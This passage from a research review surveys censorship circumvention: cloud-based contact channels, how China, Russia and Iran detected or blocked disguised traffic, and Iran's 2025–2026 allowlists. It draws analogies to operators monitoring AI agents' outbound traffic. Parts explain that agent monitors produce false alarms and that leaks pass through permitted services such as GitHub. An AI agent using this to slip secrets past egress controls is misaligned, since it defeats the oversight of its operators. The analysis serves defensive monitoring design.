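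SQS rendezvous was free at first because Amazon gives each customer a million free requests a month. As it became more popular, it exceeded that allowance, and in January 2025 it passed the million on the ninth day (Bocovich 2025, *SQS rendezvous exceeded free tier usage*). The bill was $2.04 in February and rose every month to $8.02 in May. Bocovich counted about 25 requests for each successful contact, which cost a thousandth of a cent at Amazon's price. Meek cost more than $10,000 a month in early 2018, when it was carrying everything its users read.

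In March 2025, after fixing two bugs, Bocovich told a Tor Project mailing list that the queue was "perhaps the most reliable rendezvous channel" (rendezvous is the term for this first contact). The queue still handled only a very small share of Snowflake's first contacts, so nobody knows how Amazon or a censor would respond if most users relied on it.

A prototype on Google's equivalent service gave similar results. In *Looking at the Clouds*, Vilalonga, Resende and Domingos (2024) measured 8.49 seconds to connect a user through it, compared with 1.32 seconds without it. Google took 5.23 of the 8.49 seconds to set up the user's subscription. The service was free up to 10 gigabytes a month. A censor could stop the method by blocking Google's cloud, blocking only the messaging service's domain, or finding a recognisable pattern in the traffic. Vilalonga and colleagues describe contact channels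 in general as too costly for regular traffic.

### Can bulk transfer be cheap?

*CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evades censorship using serverless functions, which are small programs that a customer uploads and a cloud company runs on request, charging for each call. The user's software sends each web request to a function abroad, which fetches the page and returns it. The operator keeps replacing the functions, so a censor gains little by blocking one.

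One relay carrying 6.76 gigabytes a month cost $0.27, which was 97% less than SpotProxy, an earlier low-cost system that rented spare cloud servers. A version that also hides the traffic from the cloud company cost $3.41. The $0.27 depends on Amazon's free allowance of a million calls a month, without which the same calls would cost $0.47. In tests with news pages, downloads and video, the basic version was slightly slower than a direct connection.

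Kang and colleagues tested it against real censorship by sending requests from a cloud server in Nanjing to 500 websites that China blocks. The basic version got a response from every site, and China blocked none of the 50 functions in more than 36 hours.

This is weak evidence that the system would last. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which China took 2 to 36 days to discover Tor's bridges, so an ordinary bridge might also have survived a day and a half. For ethical reasons they used a data centre instead of home connections, and they checked only whether each site responded. The trial also had no public users whose traffic might have attracted a censor's attention.

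Kang and colleagues discuss several ways to stop CensorLess. A censor could filter the distinctive names that Amazon gives its functions, but this would also block many business applications. An attacker could flood the functions with calls to run up the bill. The cloud company could also help the censor, but they assume it would act rationally and avoid harming its other customers. That might not protect CensorLess, since Amazon ended domain fronting without much harm to ordinary customers.

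There is much better evidence that evaders can keep using these services to make contact. Tor's queue had run in a public product for more than a year when Bocovich reported the May 2025 bill. Bulk transfer can also last for years, as meek's did, if someone keeps paying for it. CloudTransport and CensorLess are meant to cost less, but their published tests don't show that either could serve the public for long.

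### What limited these systems in practice

Fees mattered most to people who ran a service for strangers, because they could not control how much it was used. When the queue's bill rose by 50% between April and May 2025, one of Bocovich's colleagues called this concerning, even though the total was only $8.02. The colleague suggested setting a low monthly cap and letting the channel fail once it was reached. Another developer had already pointed out that if a censor queried the queue repeatedly, it would effectively be a denial-of-service attack, and Tor would have to pay for the requests.

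CloudTransport required each user to open a paid account, which revealed the user's identity to the provider and to a bank or card company. For Tor's queue, the developers avoided this by publishing one set of access credentials for everyone, with very limited permissions. Amazon's support team asked them to delete the credentials. Pu and colleagues think Amazon had probably been alerted by GitHub's automated scanner, which looks for passwords and keys published by accident. The developers found a workaround, and the channel stayed open.

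Abuse teams have tended to react to heavy traffic, complaints or known criminals. In 2013, a rail-ticket add-on sent GitHub so many requests that GitHub briefly went offline. A GitHub employee then complained to the state railway's ticket site, wrongly believing it was the source of the requests. Google suspended meek after a hacking group used it. None of these cases began with a provider noticing a small amount of odd data in a customer's account.

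Providers also cap the size and rate of requests. Amazon normally limits the data in one function call to 6 megabytes and slows down customers who make too many calls. These caps can interfere with sending a video, but not with sending a message of a kilobyte or two.

Evaders mostly assumed they had the provider's permission. Brubaker and colleagues believed that CloudTransport complied with the usual terms of service because it harmed neither the provider nor its other customers. Signal made the same assumption before Amazon threatened to suspend its account.

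The fees and caps that make it hard to serve thousands of people give an operator little protection against a small leak, because they barely affect someone who needs to move a secret only once. A password or an access key fits easily into one of Snowflake's contact messages.

### What the domain name leaves out

A filter that reads only the domain name cannot distinguish between an agent that downloads a library from a code host and one that uploads a private file there, or between an agent that reads a wiki page and one that edits it. If a storage provider serves all its customers from one domain, the filter also cannot distinguish the operator's own account from a stranger's.

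How easily a censor can block a cloud service by name depends partly on how the provider assigns domains. Skyhook's requests show only the general domain for an Amazon storage region, so a censor that blocks them by name also blocks the region's other storage. Microsoft's cloud gives each messaging resource its own domain, which Vilalonga and colleagues consider easier for censors to block. Separate domains also help an operator, who can allow only their own company's resource by name.

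A filter can record how much data passes and when, even without decrypting it. Vines concedes that a long session through cloud storage, such as a live video sent as a steady series of small uploads, could look different from normal use. But a contact through Skyhook can consist of one upload and one download, as many legitimate programs' traffic does.

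## How well did censors detect disguised traffic?

The evaders described so far hid behind services that a censor did not want to block. Many others ran their own servers and disguised the connections to them. A censor can block such a server with almost no disruption, because hardly anyone else uses it, so the hard part is finding it. China in particular built systems to find these servers. Researchers measured how those systems worked and tested whether better ones were possible. An operator who monitors an agent's permitted traffic for leaks has a similar problem, since a leak may be one or two connections among a great many ordinary ones.

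### Imitating a popular program

Some early tools copied the traffic of a program that censors tolerated. SkypeMorph made Tor traffic look like a Skype video call, StegoTorus imitated Skype or ordinary web browsing, and CensorSpoofer imitated internet phone calls. The designers of the two Skype imitators expected censors to analyse traffic statistically, so they tried to match the sizes and timing of real packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

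*The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) compared these imitators with genuine programs on a laboratory network where the researchers could drop or alter packets. Both Skype imitators passed the statistical tests but failed much simpler ones. For example, neither had the second connection that controls a genuine Skype call. SkypeMorph failed four of the seven groups of tests that required only watching the traffic, and StegoTorus failed six. StegoTorus also hid data in imitation PDF files that lacked an index found in real ones. Its designers had assumed that a censor would need a lot of computing power to check such files, but a simple filter could spot the missing index as the data went past.

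Houmansadr and colleagues then considered hypothetical versions that added the missing pieces, but these would also fail because the parts of a real program respond to each other. When the researchers dropped a few packets from a genuine Skype call, activity on the control connection rose at once. When they closed the control connection, the call ended. An imitation would have to reproduce all such reactions, as well as the bugs of a particular version of Skype, while a censor needs to find only a few differences.

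These were laboratory attacks on prototypes, but censors were already using simpler tests of the same kind. Houmansadr and colleagues recount that Iran blocked Tor for several weeks in 2011 after noticing an unusual number that Tor used when setting up encryption.

The three researchers concluded that evaders should use real programs and services instead of imitating them. A year later they published CloudTransport, which sends real requests to a storage provider. Their tests for bad imitations would not help an operator whose agent leaks data through a permitted service, because an agent that uploads a file to GitHub is really using GitHub.

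### Connecting to the suspect

China's censors also tested suspicious servers by connecting to them as a user would, which researchers call active probing. If a server answered using a forbidden tool's protocol, the firewall blocked it. In 2011 the administrator of a server outside China noticed random-looking data arriving from Chinese addresses soon after genuine users had logged in from China. A year later, a researcher found similar probes aimed at Tor's private relays.

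*Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) draws on three sources of data about the probes. Over about three months, six computers on two Chinese networks repeatedly contacted six private Tor relays that the researchers had set up in Amazon's cloud. Nine other relays, which nobody in China contacted, served as controls. For a day, the researchers also made one server in France look like about 600 relays, to attract as many probes as possible. One of the researchers also had logs from a working server that went back five years.

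Most probes of the French server arrived within a second of the connection that triggered them, with a median delay of 552 milliseconds. In 2011, the censors had apparently worked through a queue every 15 minutes. Across the datasets, Ensafi and colleagues counted 16,083 addresses that sent probes, and 95% of those in the five-year logs appeared only once. Patterns in the packet numbering suggested that just a few programs controlled all these addresses.

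The firewall blocked most ordinary Tor connections, which succeeded only 2% and 12% of the time from the two Chinese networks. But connections disguised with obfs2 or obfs3, two tools that make Tor traffic look random, succeeded between 86% and 98% of the time. This surprised the researchers because China was sending probes for both tools. The firewall could evidently recognise the tools but did not block them consistently.

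Probing also makes an inaccurate detector more useful. A censor can probe every server that looks suspicious and block only those that respond like an evasion tool, so a wrongly suspected website receives an extra connection instead of being blocked. Wu, Sippe and colleagues report in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023) that China began to use this combination against Shadowsocks, a popular proxy tool, in May 2019. The firewall selected servers to probe by the length and randomness of the first packet. Developers redesigned their servers to resist probes, and these versions stayed unblocked in China from September 2020 until November 2021.

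Probing works when the server exists for evasion. If an operator probes a permitted code host, the result will not reveal what an agent has just uploaded there, because the server really is a code host.

### Blocking whatever looks random

A TLS connection starts with a partly readable handshake, but Shadowsocks and similar tools encrypt everything from the first byte so that a censor finds no pattern to match. On 6 November 2021, users of these tools in China reported that their servers had stopped working. China's firewall had begun blocking this traffic as it passed, without first probing the server.

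Wu and colleagues sent specially made data from computers in China to servers in San Francisco that accepted connections and never replied. When a connection triggered the firewall, the firewall blocked further connections from the same client to the same port on that server for three minutes, so the researchers could clearly tell that the data had been detected. Because the firewall did not react every time, they sent the same data up to 25 times before concluding that it did not trigger blocking.

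The firewall exempted traffic that looked ordinary, such as a recognisable web connection or one whose first packet contained plenty of readable text, and blocked the rest. It had no definition of an evasion tool. Wu and colleagues call the rules crude but efficient. The firewall could apply them to a single packet without decrypting anything or keeping a record of earlier traffic.

To estimate the collateral damage, the researchers ran the same rules on live traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of connections. China reduced the damage by applying them to only about 26% of connections to certain data-centre addresses. If the error rate on that traffic is the same as at the university, the firewall would wrongly block about 0.16% of ordinary connections to those addresses, or one in 640. The real damage may have been greater, since each mistake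 also blocked connections to the same port for the next three minutes.

The 26% figure is the share of connections the firewall checked, not the share of traffic it blocked or the share of evasion servers it detected. Browsing through a proxy opens many connections, and each one gives the firewall another chance to react. At 26% per connection, the chance of making ten connections without a block is about 5%.

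Wu and colleagues told the makers of several tools what they had found. The makers began adapting their software in January 2022, and users reported that the changes still worked in February 2023. The firewall stopped this kind of blocking on 15 March 2023, according to a timeline in Wu's slides for a talk of the same title. The blocking began just before a meeting of the Communist Party's central committee and ended two days after a national political session. This suggests that how much a censor values stopping evasion varies with politics, although a few coinciding dates can't prove it. The censors may also have dropped the rules because they no longer caught much.

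### Encryption inside encryption

A person who visits a website through an encrypted proxy makes two encrypted connections, one inside the other. The browser completes a TLS handshake with the website inside the proxy's connection. The proxy's encryption hides the contents of that handshake but not the size, timing or direction of its packets. Direct visits to websites rarely contain a handshake inside another encrypted connection.

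*Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for this pattern. The researchers ran it inside Merit, an American internet provider serving more than a million users, and tested it on 23 configurations of proxy software, including tools that millions of people use. For every tool in its standard configuration, the detector caught more than 70% of connections. Unlike the tests for bad Skype imitations, it did not depend on a mistake in one program.

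Over 30 days, the detector processed more than 110 million connections with a false positive rate of at most 0.0544%. That is about a tenth of the rate Wu and colleagues estimated for China's rules. At Merit's volume, this rate would still produce up to 60,000 false alarms a month, or 2,000 a day.

Xue and colleagues argue that a censor can miss some connections because one detection is enough to block a proxy server. If each connection had a 70% chance of detection, independently of the others, a proxy would have less than a 1 in 400 chance of going undetected after five connections. But innocent servers also receive many connections, and if each had a 0.0544% chance of causing a false alarm, a server with 1,000 connections would have a 42% chance of at least one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a website that resembles a proxy once will probably do so again. A censor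 could wait for several alarms before blocking a server, but would then have to keep records on a very large number of servers.

The experiment ran on a real network, but its censor was hypothetical. A later laboratory study by Xue, Stanley and colleagues, *The Discriminative Power of Cross Layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*, describes another fingerprint that comes from the way proxies route traffic.

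### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Because evasive connections are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose a network carries 10 million connections, 100 of them evasive, and a detector catches 90% of the evasive ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would catch 90 evasive connections and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 would be real.

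Let *r* again be the share of evasive connections that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, and let *b* be the share of all connections that are evasive, called the base rate. The share of alarms that are real is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is one in 100,000. Raising *r* to 100% would add only 10 hits, and there would still be 10,000 false alarms. Lowering *f* helps much more, and so does looking where evasion is more common. If one connection in 1,000 were evasive, the original detector would produce 9,000 hits and 9,990 false alarms, so nearly half its alarms would be real. China's decision to check only certain data centres may have had this effect, since people who run proxies often rent servers there.

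A second test can also remove most of the false alarms. If active probing wrongly confirmed one innocent server in 1,000, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 10, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's.

If a fleet of AI agents makes 100,000 requests a day to permitted destinations, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 100 false alarms a day. If one of the day's requests is a leak, the detector has a 90% chance of flagging it. The table shows how the number of false alarms changes with the false positive rate.

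| False positive rate | Source of the rate | False alarms in 10 million connections | False alarms in 100,000 agent requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | A rate Xue and colleagues say can be impractical for a censor | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6% | China's rules on university traffic, from Wu and colleagues | 60,000 | 600 |
| 0.1% | The example above | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0544% | Upper limit for nested encryption, from Xue and colleagues | 5,440 | 54 |

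We cannot predict from these rates how a detector would perform on agents. The researchers measured them on people's traffic, using detectors that look for proxies, and a strict allowlist would block an unknown proxy anyway. The table shows only the consequences of a given error rate.

The burden of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. At five minutes each, one person could review 100 alarms in a little over eight hours, while 10,000 would take more than 800 hours. An operator, with its smaller volume, could therefore use human review where a national censor would have to block automatically. If the operator also blocked automatically, its agents would lose about 100 legitimate requests a day. Either way, the detector misses one leak in ten, which may matter more to an operator than to a censor.

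### Which methods censors chose

Academic papers on detection often report high accuracy on test data in which evasive traffic is far more common than on a real network. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Wails and colleagues, who built better detectors than earlier researchers had, including one for Snowflake. They found these detectors still far too imprecise when evasive traffic was as rare as it is in practice.

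A 2016 review by Tschantz and colleagues compared what researchers worried about with what censors did. Bocovich and colleagues summarise its finding as a preference among censors for simple, precise rules that gave the same answer every time. Censors avoided methods that needed a lot of computation, required storing information about earlier traffic, or had more than a negligible false positive rate. Bocovich and colleagues say their experience with Snowflake supports this, and that academics have historically overestimated the importance of analysing packet sizes and timing.

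China's 2021 rules only partly fit the review's description. They were simple and worked on one packet, but they had a noticeable error rate and the firewall applied them at random. The censor seems to have accepted an imprecise rule because it could limit where and how often the rule did harm. There is also one report of a more statistical method, from a user in China who in May 2023 described slow connections that seemed to depend on packet sizes and timing, in traffic with one layer of encryption inside another. Snowflake's developers ran speed tests and found no sign of the slowdown, and the number of users did not visibly fall.

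### Snowflake under attack

Snowflake's developers have published a long record of attempts to block it, which makes it good evidence of what censors do in practice. Volunteers run proxies, mostly as a browser extension, that exchange data with users over WebRTC, the technology browsers use for video calls. In early 2024 the proxies had about 140,000 internet addresses a day, and in measurements from January 2023 half the pool changed in about 20 hours. In March 2024 Snowflake had around 35,000 users at any one time and carried about 29 terabytes a day.

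In May 2019, while Snowflake was still in testing, China blocked the addresses of its few permanent proxies. This stopped being a problem as more volunteers ran proxies. On 1 December 2021, some Russian providers began to block Snowflake along with most other routes into Tor. Their filters identified Snowflake by a small peculiarity in its handshake, caused by a software bug. Researchers had described it in 2020.

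The developers released a fix within a few weeks. During December the number of Snowflake users in Russia rose from about 400 to more than 4,000, because the crackdown had also affected other tools. A second Russian rule appeared in May 2022 and was gone by July. Bocovich and colleagues speculate that it caused too many false positives or did not work well. Its replacement matched another peculiarity described in the 2020 research. Snowflake's developers did not remove that peculiarity until February 2023, after a steep fall in Russian users that the rule may have helped cause.

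Laboratory research had therefore predicted two of the three Russian rules, and both of those rules relied on an exact quirk in the handshake. Filters also varied within Russia, so whether Snowflake worked depended on the date and the provider. In *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities*, Xue, Huremagic and colleagues (2025) likewise found that some national systems contain several kinds of filtering device.

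Iran briefly became Snowflake's largest source of users during the 2022 protests, but Snowflake lost most of them when censors blocked one common form of its handshake. The number of users in Iran recovered after another software fix. China's most visible disruption of Snowflake after 2019 lasted three days in May 2023 and roughly halved the number of users there.

Turkmenistan's censor was the bluntest and did the most damage relative to the number of Snowflake users in the country. Snowflake never had more than a few dozen users there, and the count suddenly fell to zero on two occasions. The authorities blocked large ranges of addresses and a standard port that many calling programs use. Bocovich and colleagues explain that the country's network was already so restricted that a little more collateral damage hardly mattered.

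Snowflake lost some users for reasons other than detection. In March 2024, the CDN behind its default contact channel stopped supporting domain fronting, and the number of users immediately fell by about 30%.

### Collecting the addresses

Snowflake gives the address of a proxy to anyone who asks, including censors. In *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026) tested how many addresses a censor could collect this way. From 8 May to 24 June 2025, two programs posing as users repeatedly asked for proxies and collected 21,443 addresses. The researchers stored these only in scrambled form to protect the volunteers who run the proxies.

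The programs found fewer new addresses over time, from about 67 per 1,000 replies in the first week to about 18 in the last. If a censor had stopped updating its list of addresses, the list would still have covered 79% of the proxies seen the next day and about 65% of those seen two weeks later.

To estimate the effect on users, Chen and colleagues assumed that a censor had blocked every address seen on earlier days. If a share *p* of the proxies offered is still unblocked, a user fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before reaching one. By 24 June the average was about 25 or 26 failures, depending on the type of connection, so fewer than 4% of the proxies offered would have worked. The two programs had seen only a small part of the whole pool, but Snowflake kept offering the same stable, high-capacity proxies. The researchers still call this level of disruption manageable.

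Blocking whole networks was far more effective. The programs had found proxies in almost 1,000 networks, mostly home internet providers. Blocking the 1% of these networks that appeared most often would have cut off just over 30% of the observed proxies. It would have affected none of the 100 most popular websites and 2.45% of the top million. If a censor blocked every network seen on earlier days, the average number of failures would rise to 1,349 for one type of connection and 3,014 for the other.

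These figures probably understate the collateral damage, because home networks host few websites. Blocking a large foreign provider would also disrupt calls, games and other direct connections to its customers, but Chen and colleagues left that disruption for later research. They also assumed that real users receive the same mix of proxies as their two programs did. They do not report a censor using this attack against today's Snowflake, and its developers have begun adding protections against it.

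A censor that collects addresses this way does not need to recognise disguised traffic. Every address it receives belongs to a Snowflake proxy, so the base-rate problem hardly arises. Errors come later, if the censor blocks whole networks to avoid having to keep the list up to date.

### How much evasion persists in China

After more than a decade of these efforts, China has a large retail market for commercial proxy services that evade censorship, known as "airports". *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified 3,431 active airports by searching advertisements on Telegram and scanning the web for their sales pages.

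They also surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get past the firewall, between October 2024 and January 2025. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 55% used airports while 55% ran their own proxy. Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. Respondents found the survey through online communities that discuss circumvention, so they were probably more skilled and motivated than most evaders. The survey also did not measure how many people in China evade the firewall. The count of active services does not have this selection bias, so it is better evidence that evasion remains common.

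Habib and colleagues subscribed to 35 airports and found that these services often outperformed direct connections to foreign sites that China does not block. Customers connect to a server inside China, which passes their traffic to another server abroad, reportedly over leased private lines. Detection at the national firewall is only one of the threats to such a service.

Airports advertise publicly, and many accept payment through Alipay and WeChat Pay, which the government can monitor. The authorities may therefore tolerate some of the trade, so the airports' survival is weak evidence that the firewall cannot detect them. The authorities do shut airports down, and users complain of the disruption. Many airports also censor their own customers. Of the 15 that researchers tested for this, 12 blocked sites connected with the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and nine blocked overseas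 news outlets.

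## What happened when states moved to allowlists themselves?

Most of the filters described so far were blocklists. Behind an allowlist, a new relay server fails however well it is disguised, because nobody has approved it. Iran moved towards allowlisting in stages and in 2026 applied it to about 90 million people, which makes Iran's case the closest precedent for an AI agent behind an egress allowlist. Russia drew up its own allowlist for mobile networks.

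### Approved kinds of traffic

Iran's early allowlists covered kinds of traffic, not destinations. Before the June 2013 election, it slowed connections that used an unapproved protocol or used an approved one abnormally, according to *Efficacy of Full-Packet Encryption in Mitigating Protocol Detection* (2024). By 2020 its rule applied only to the three ports (numbers that usually indicate which kind of program should receive incoming traffic) normally used for DNS, HTTP and HTTPS. On those ports, Iran permitted only those three protocols.

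This caught evasion tools that sent random-looking data through a port meant for web traffic. The tools' developers could get around it by redesigning the protocol, which is why the 2024 paper left the Iranian rules out of its tests. The filter checked the format of a connection but not who was at the other end.

Iran went much further in June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel. *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), by the digital rights organisation Miaan Group and two partners, describes a shutdown that began on 18 June and cut traffic with the rest of the world by about 90%. The country still looked connected from outside because its networks kept sending the route announcements that tell other networks how to reach them, but the national gateway discarded the traffic. The authorities also gave false answers to DNS lookups, blocked protocols outside an approved set and filtered out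 particular evasion tools.

In its 2019 shutdown, Iran had withdrawn many of the routes themselves. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that the share of Iranian address blocks with a public route fell from 85.1% to 54.7% that year, but stayed between 80% and 88% during the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, explains why Iran kept the routes up in *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026). Doing so lets the authorities give chosen users full access while denying it to everyone else.

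Iran could tolerate this because it had spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic network for banking, government services and shops. The network lowered *H*, the harm from blocking foreign traffic. Miaan Group concludes that the network has weakened evasion strategies that depend on a government's fear of collateral damage.

Anonymous, Niere and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, were already testing Iranian filtering from a rented server inside the country when the war began. At first, about 15% of the 9,000 popular domains they tried were blocked over ordinary encrypted web connections, and almost none were blocked over QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. Shortly before the shutdown, 17% were blocked over ordinary connections, but QUIC had stopped working for every domain. Blocking of one of the two forms of DNS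 lookup they tested had also risen from 15% to 97%. At least on the one network they tested from, Iran was blocking whole protocols before it cut off nearly everything. QUIC was still blocked after the shutdown ended.

### A short list of services

On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran shut down almost all communication. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compiles a timeline from public monitoring data and figures from one company that carries Iranian traffic abroad. Traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45. This time the authorities also cut off the domestic network, landlines and the SIM cards that normally gave some people unfiltered access.

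Google Search briefly came back on 18 January while most of the network was still dark. Broader access returned from 26 January, and monitoring groups described it as an allowlist. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran’s Internet* (2026), from a project of the Miaan Group, listed the permitted foreign services:

- Google and Bing search, and Google Maps
- Gmail, Outlook and Google Meet
- the Google and Apple app stores, and the websites of Apple and Samsung
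- GitHub and ChatGPT
- PlayStation

Access varied by provider. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X worked only through circumvention tools, and WhatsApp and LinkedIn, which had been open, now had much the same restrictions.

Traffic stood at about a quarter of its earlier level on 27 January. Aceto and colleagues cite this figure to describe the "new normal", but it comes from the first day or so of the recovery. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) put traffic at 58.9% of its earlier level by 12 February. By then, use of Gmail, Google Maps and the Firefox browser was close to normal, but YouTube had not recovered.

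It is unclear how strictly Iran enforced the list. Aceto and colleagues note that the monitoring organisation NetBlocks called the system an allowlist without publishing evidence. They rely instead on tests by volunteers for OONI, a censorship-measurement project, in which WhatsApp was generally reachable before the shutdown and blocked afterwards. But adding WhatsApp to an ordinary blocklist could produce the same result. The selective return of Google Search on 18 January is better evidence of an allowlist. The National (2026) reported that the Iranian government denied filtering or allowlisting access and called the accusations "entirely baseless".

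### Russia's published list

Russia began shutting down mobile internet region by region in 2025, citing Ukrainian drones. That September, its digital ministry published a list of sites that would stay available on phones during these shutdowns. The list included state services, the large domestic platforms VK and Yandex, online marketplaces, the national payment system and Max, a messaging app that the state promotes.

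Iran's list contained mostly foreign services that businesses needed and the domestic network could not replace, while Russia already had domestic versions of most popular services, so its ministry could leave out foreign ones. This removed foreign code hosts and mail providers as a way out, but the list still included VK, where anyone can post and people elsewhere can read it. Small businesses whose sites were not on the list lost their mobile customers until the shutdown ended. The published list is evidence of what Russia meant to permit, but not of how many people got past it.

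### Approved people

Iran also granted access to particular people. From 15 January 2026, merchants could use the international internet at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce if they showed a business card, registered the addresses of their devices and signed a promise not to misuse the access. The connection worked only in designated parts of the building. Filterwatch took this account from a field report by Zoomit, an Iranian technology site.

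The authorities relied much more on such exemptions during the next shutdown, which began on 28 February within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes. Madory compares the two shutdowns in *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026). Almost no traffic entered Iran in the first ten days of January's shutdown because the authorities had not yet set up broad exceptions. By April the permitted traffic was orders of magnitude larger than in those ten days, though still a small fraction of normal.

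Iranian officials, state media figures and government allies used "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. A government spokesperson said in March that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found networks of exempted accounts posting steadily on X while most Iranians were offline. Loyalty had not guaranteed access in January, when even the state news agency IRNA was cut off, according to an earlier ASL19 (2026) analysis of 50,000 posts on 48 Telegram news channels.

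On 14 April Iran's government formally introduced "Internet Pro", a paid service that gave approved businesses and state bodies unfiltered access (IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026)). IPinfo, a company that maps internet addresses, says the scheme was meant to admit groups including holders of commercial cards, registered freelancers and academics. By then Iran was using allowlists both for the services that ordinary people could reach and for the people who could reach everything.

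### How many people still got out

Most of the evidence on evasion comes from the makers of circumvention tools and from monitoring groups. Aceto and colleagues say their sources are mainly grey literature (reports published outside academic journals). Many of these reports draw on the same few sets of measurements, and most come from organisations based in the United States. The table covers the tools for which there is some evidence in each period.

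| Period | What got through | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Psiphon, for nearly 1.5 million people at the height of the shutdown; some connections by Ceno, a browser that shares pages between users; very few Tor users | The developers' own counts, which use different measures |
| 8 to 18 January 2026 | Satellite terminals; no known tool that used ordinary connections | Near-zero national traffic and field reports, but no tests of the tools |
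| Late January 2026 | Tor; Psiphon, with over four million daily users as traffic returned; more VPNs than before | OONI tests for Tor, a figure reported by Madory for Psiphon, user reports for VPNs |

Psiphon still had 1.5 million users in June 2025, about a third of its usual number. Miaan Group credits the tool's ability to switch between protocols, which let it use channels the authorities had left open for logistics, finance and government. But user counts overstate how well these tools worked, because many people who connected could do little more than send text. The average Lantern user's data use fell from 0.24 gigabytes on 12 June to 0.01 gigabytes on 20 June, a drop of about 96%.

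Aceto and colleagues conclude that allowlisting works against virtually all evasion tools that use a country's ordinary connections. Their evidence comes from 8 to 18 January, when Iran was blocking almost all traffic. A near-total shutdown stops almost any tool, so this is weak evidence about an allowlist that permits enough access for people to work.

Evasion recovered quickly in the weeks that followed. OONI's tests found Psiphon still blocked, yet Madory reports more than four million daily users during the phased return of traffic. Both can be true because a tool that tries many methods can fail a standard test and still connect. If 1.5 million was a third of Psiphon's normal audience in 2025, that audience was about 4.5 million, so the tool had regained most of its users. The allowlist did make evasion harder for people without technical skills. Filterwatch describes advanced users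 who ran relays on permitted networks, which took knowledge and equipment that most people lacked.

Some people avoided the filter altogether. Press reports cited by Aceto and colleagues say that civil rights groups had helped smuggle about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into Iran since 2022. The government jammed the signals, and some areas lost up to 80% of the data at times. Filterwatch estimates that shared terminals connected thousands of people in January. Others used apps that pass messages directly between nearby phones but don't connect them to the internet. One of these, Noghteha, was downloaded more than 72,000 times in three days.

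### Where the leaks came from

In June 2025, GitHub stayed accessible in Iran through a permitted address. According to user reports that Anonymous and colleagues cite, Iranians used it to discuss the shutdown, mostly ways around the restrictions. They didn't have to defeat the filter, because the list permitted GitHub and GitHub lets anyone post text. GitHub, which China had found too useful to block, was on Iran's list again in January 2026, along with Gmail and Outlook, which people can use to send protest videos abroad as well as invoices.

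Some exempted users also leaked access during the spring shutdown by sharing their connections with people who had none. Madory describes a government crackdown on this sharing. Permitted traffic, then less than 1% of Iran's normal total, fell visibly on 2, 5 and 15 March, and the last fall reportedly coincided with action against exempted users and organisations. Tying access to registered people did not stop them from sharing it, though it may have made them easier to find and cut off.

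Enforcement itself seems to have failed less often. On 12 March, service came back for 40 minutes on a large fixed-line network while its routing was unstable, and Madory suspects the instability had removed the block. This record would not include brief or local lapses that outside monitors missed.

Some traffic never passed through the filter. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that several networks that stayed visible from abroad during the spring shutdown connected through foreign companies and bypassed the national gateway. SabaIdea, which runs two Iranian video services, had five of its 15 address blocks on a foreign CDN. Iran's gateway operator could not have cut those off without disrupting the CDN's other customers. But the fact that people abroad could still reach these services is not evidence that ordinary Iranians could reach the internet outside Iran.

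The same study found that scans from outside a network can overstate how much is leaking through. Internet-wide scans usually found about 935,000 responding computers in Iran. The number fell to around 10,000 or 11,000 in late March, then rose to 73,000 by 19 May, a week before the shutdown ended. The rise came from a device at Iran's gateway that sent empty replies on behalf of addresses with no computer behind them, though it looked like a gradual reopening. The researchers showed this by probing every address in 20 blocks and getting replies even from addresses that cannot belong to a machine. After the shutdown, the scans counted 3.3 million computers, of which about three million did not exist. Separate tests of one address in each Iranian block found only about 2% reachable throughout the apparent recovery.

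Nobody has worked out how much each kind of leak contributed, but on this evidence, most of the leakage came through access that Iran had deliberately granted to a service or a person. An operator who perfectly enforces an agent's allowlist would still face leaks through the access that the list permits.

### What it cost Iran

Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said in January that the total blackout cost the economy about 5 trillion tomans a day. Filterwatch puts the loss over 18 days at 90 trillion tomans. For the spring shutdown, IODA, an academic project that monitors outages, cites the Iranian fact-checking site FactNameh's estimate of about $40 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't* gives $37.35 million a day in direct losses, or around $3.3 billion over nearly 90 days. These estimates cover whole shutdowns and don't isolate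 what the country lost because a permitted list was too short, which would be the more useful figure to compare with an operator's allowlist.

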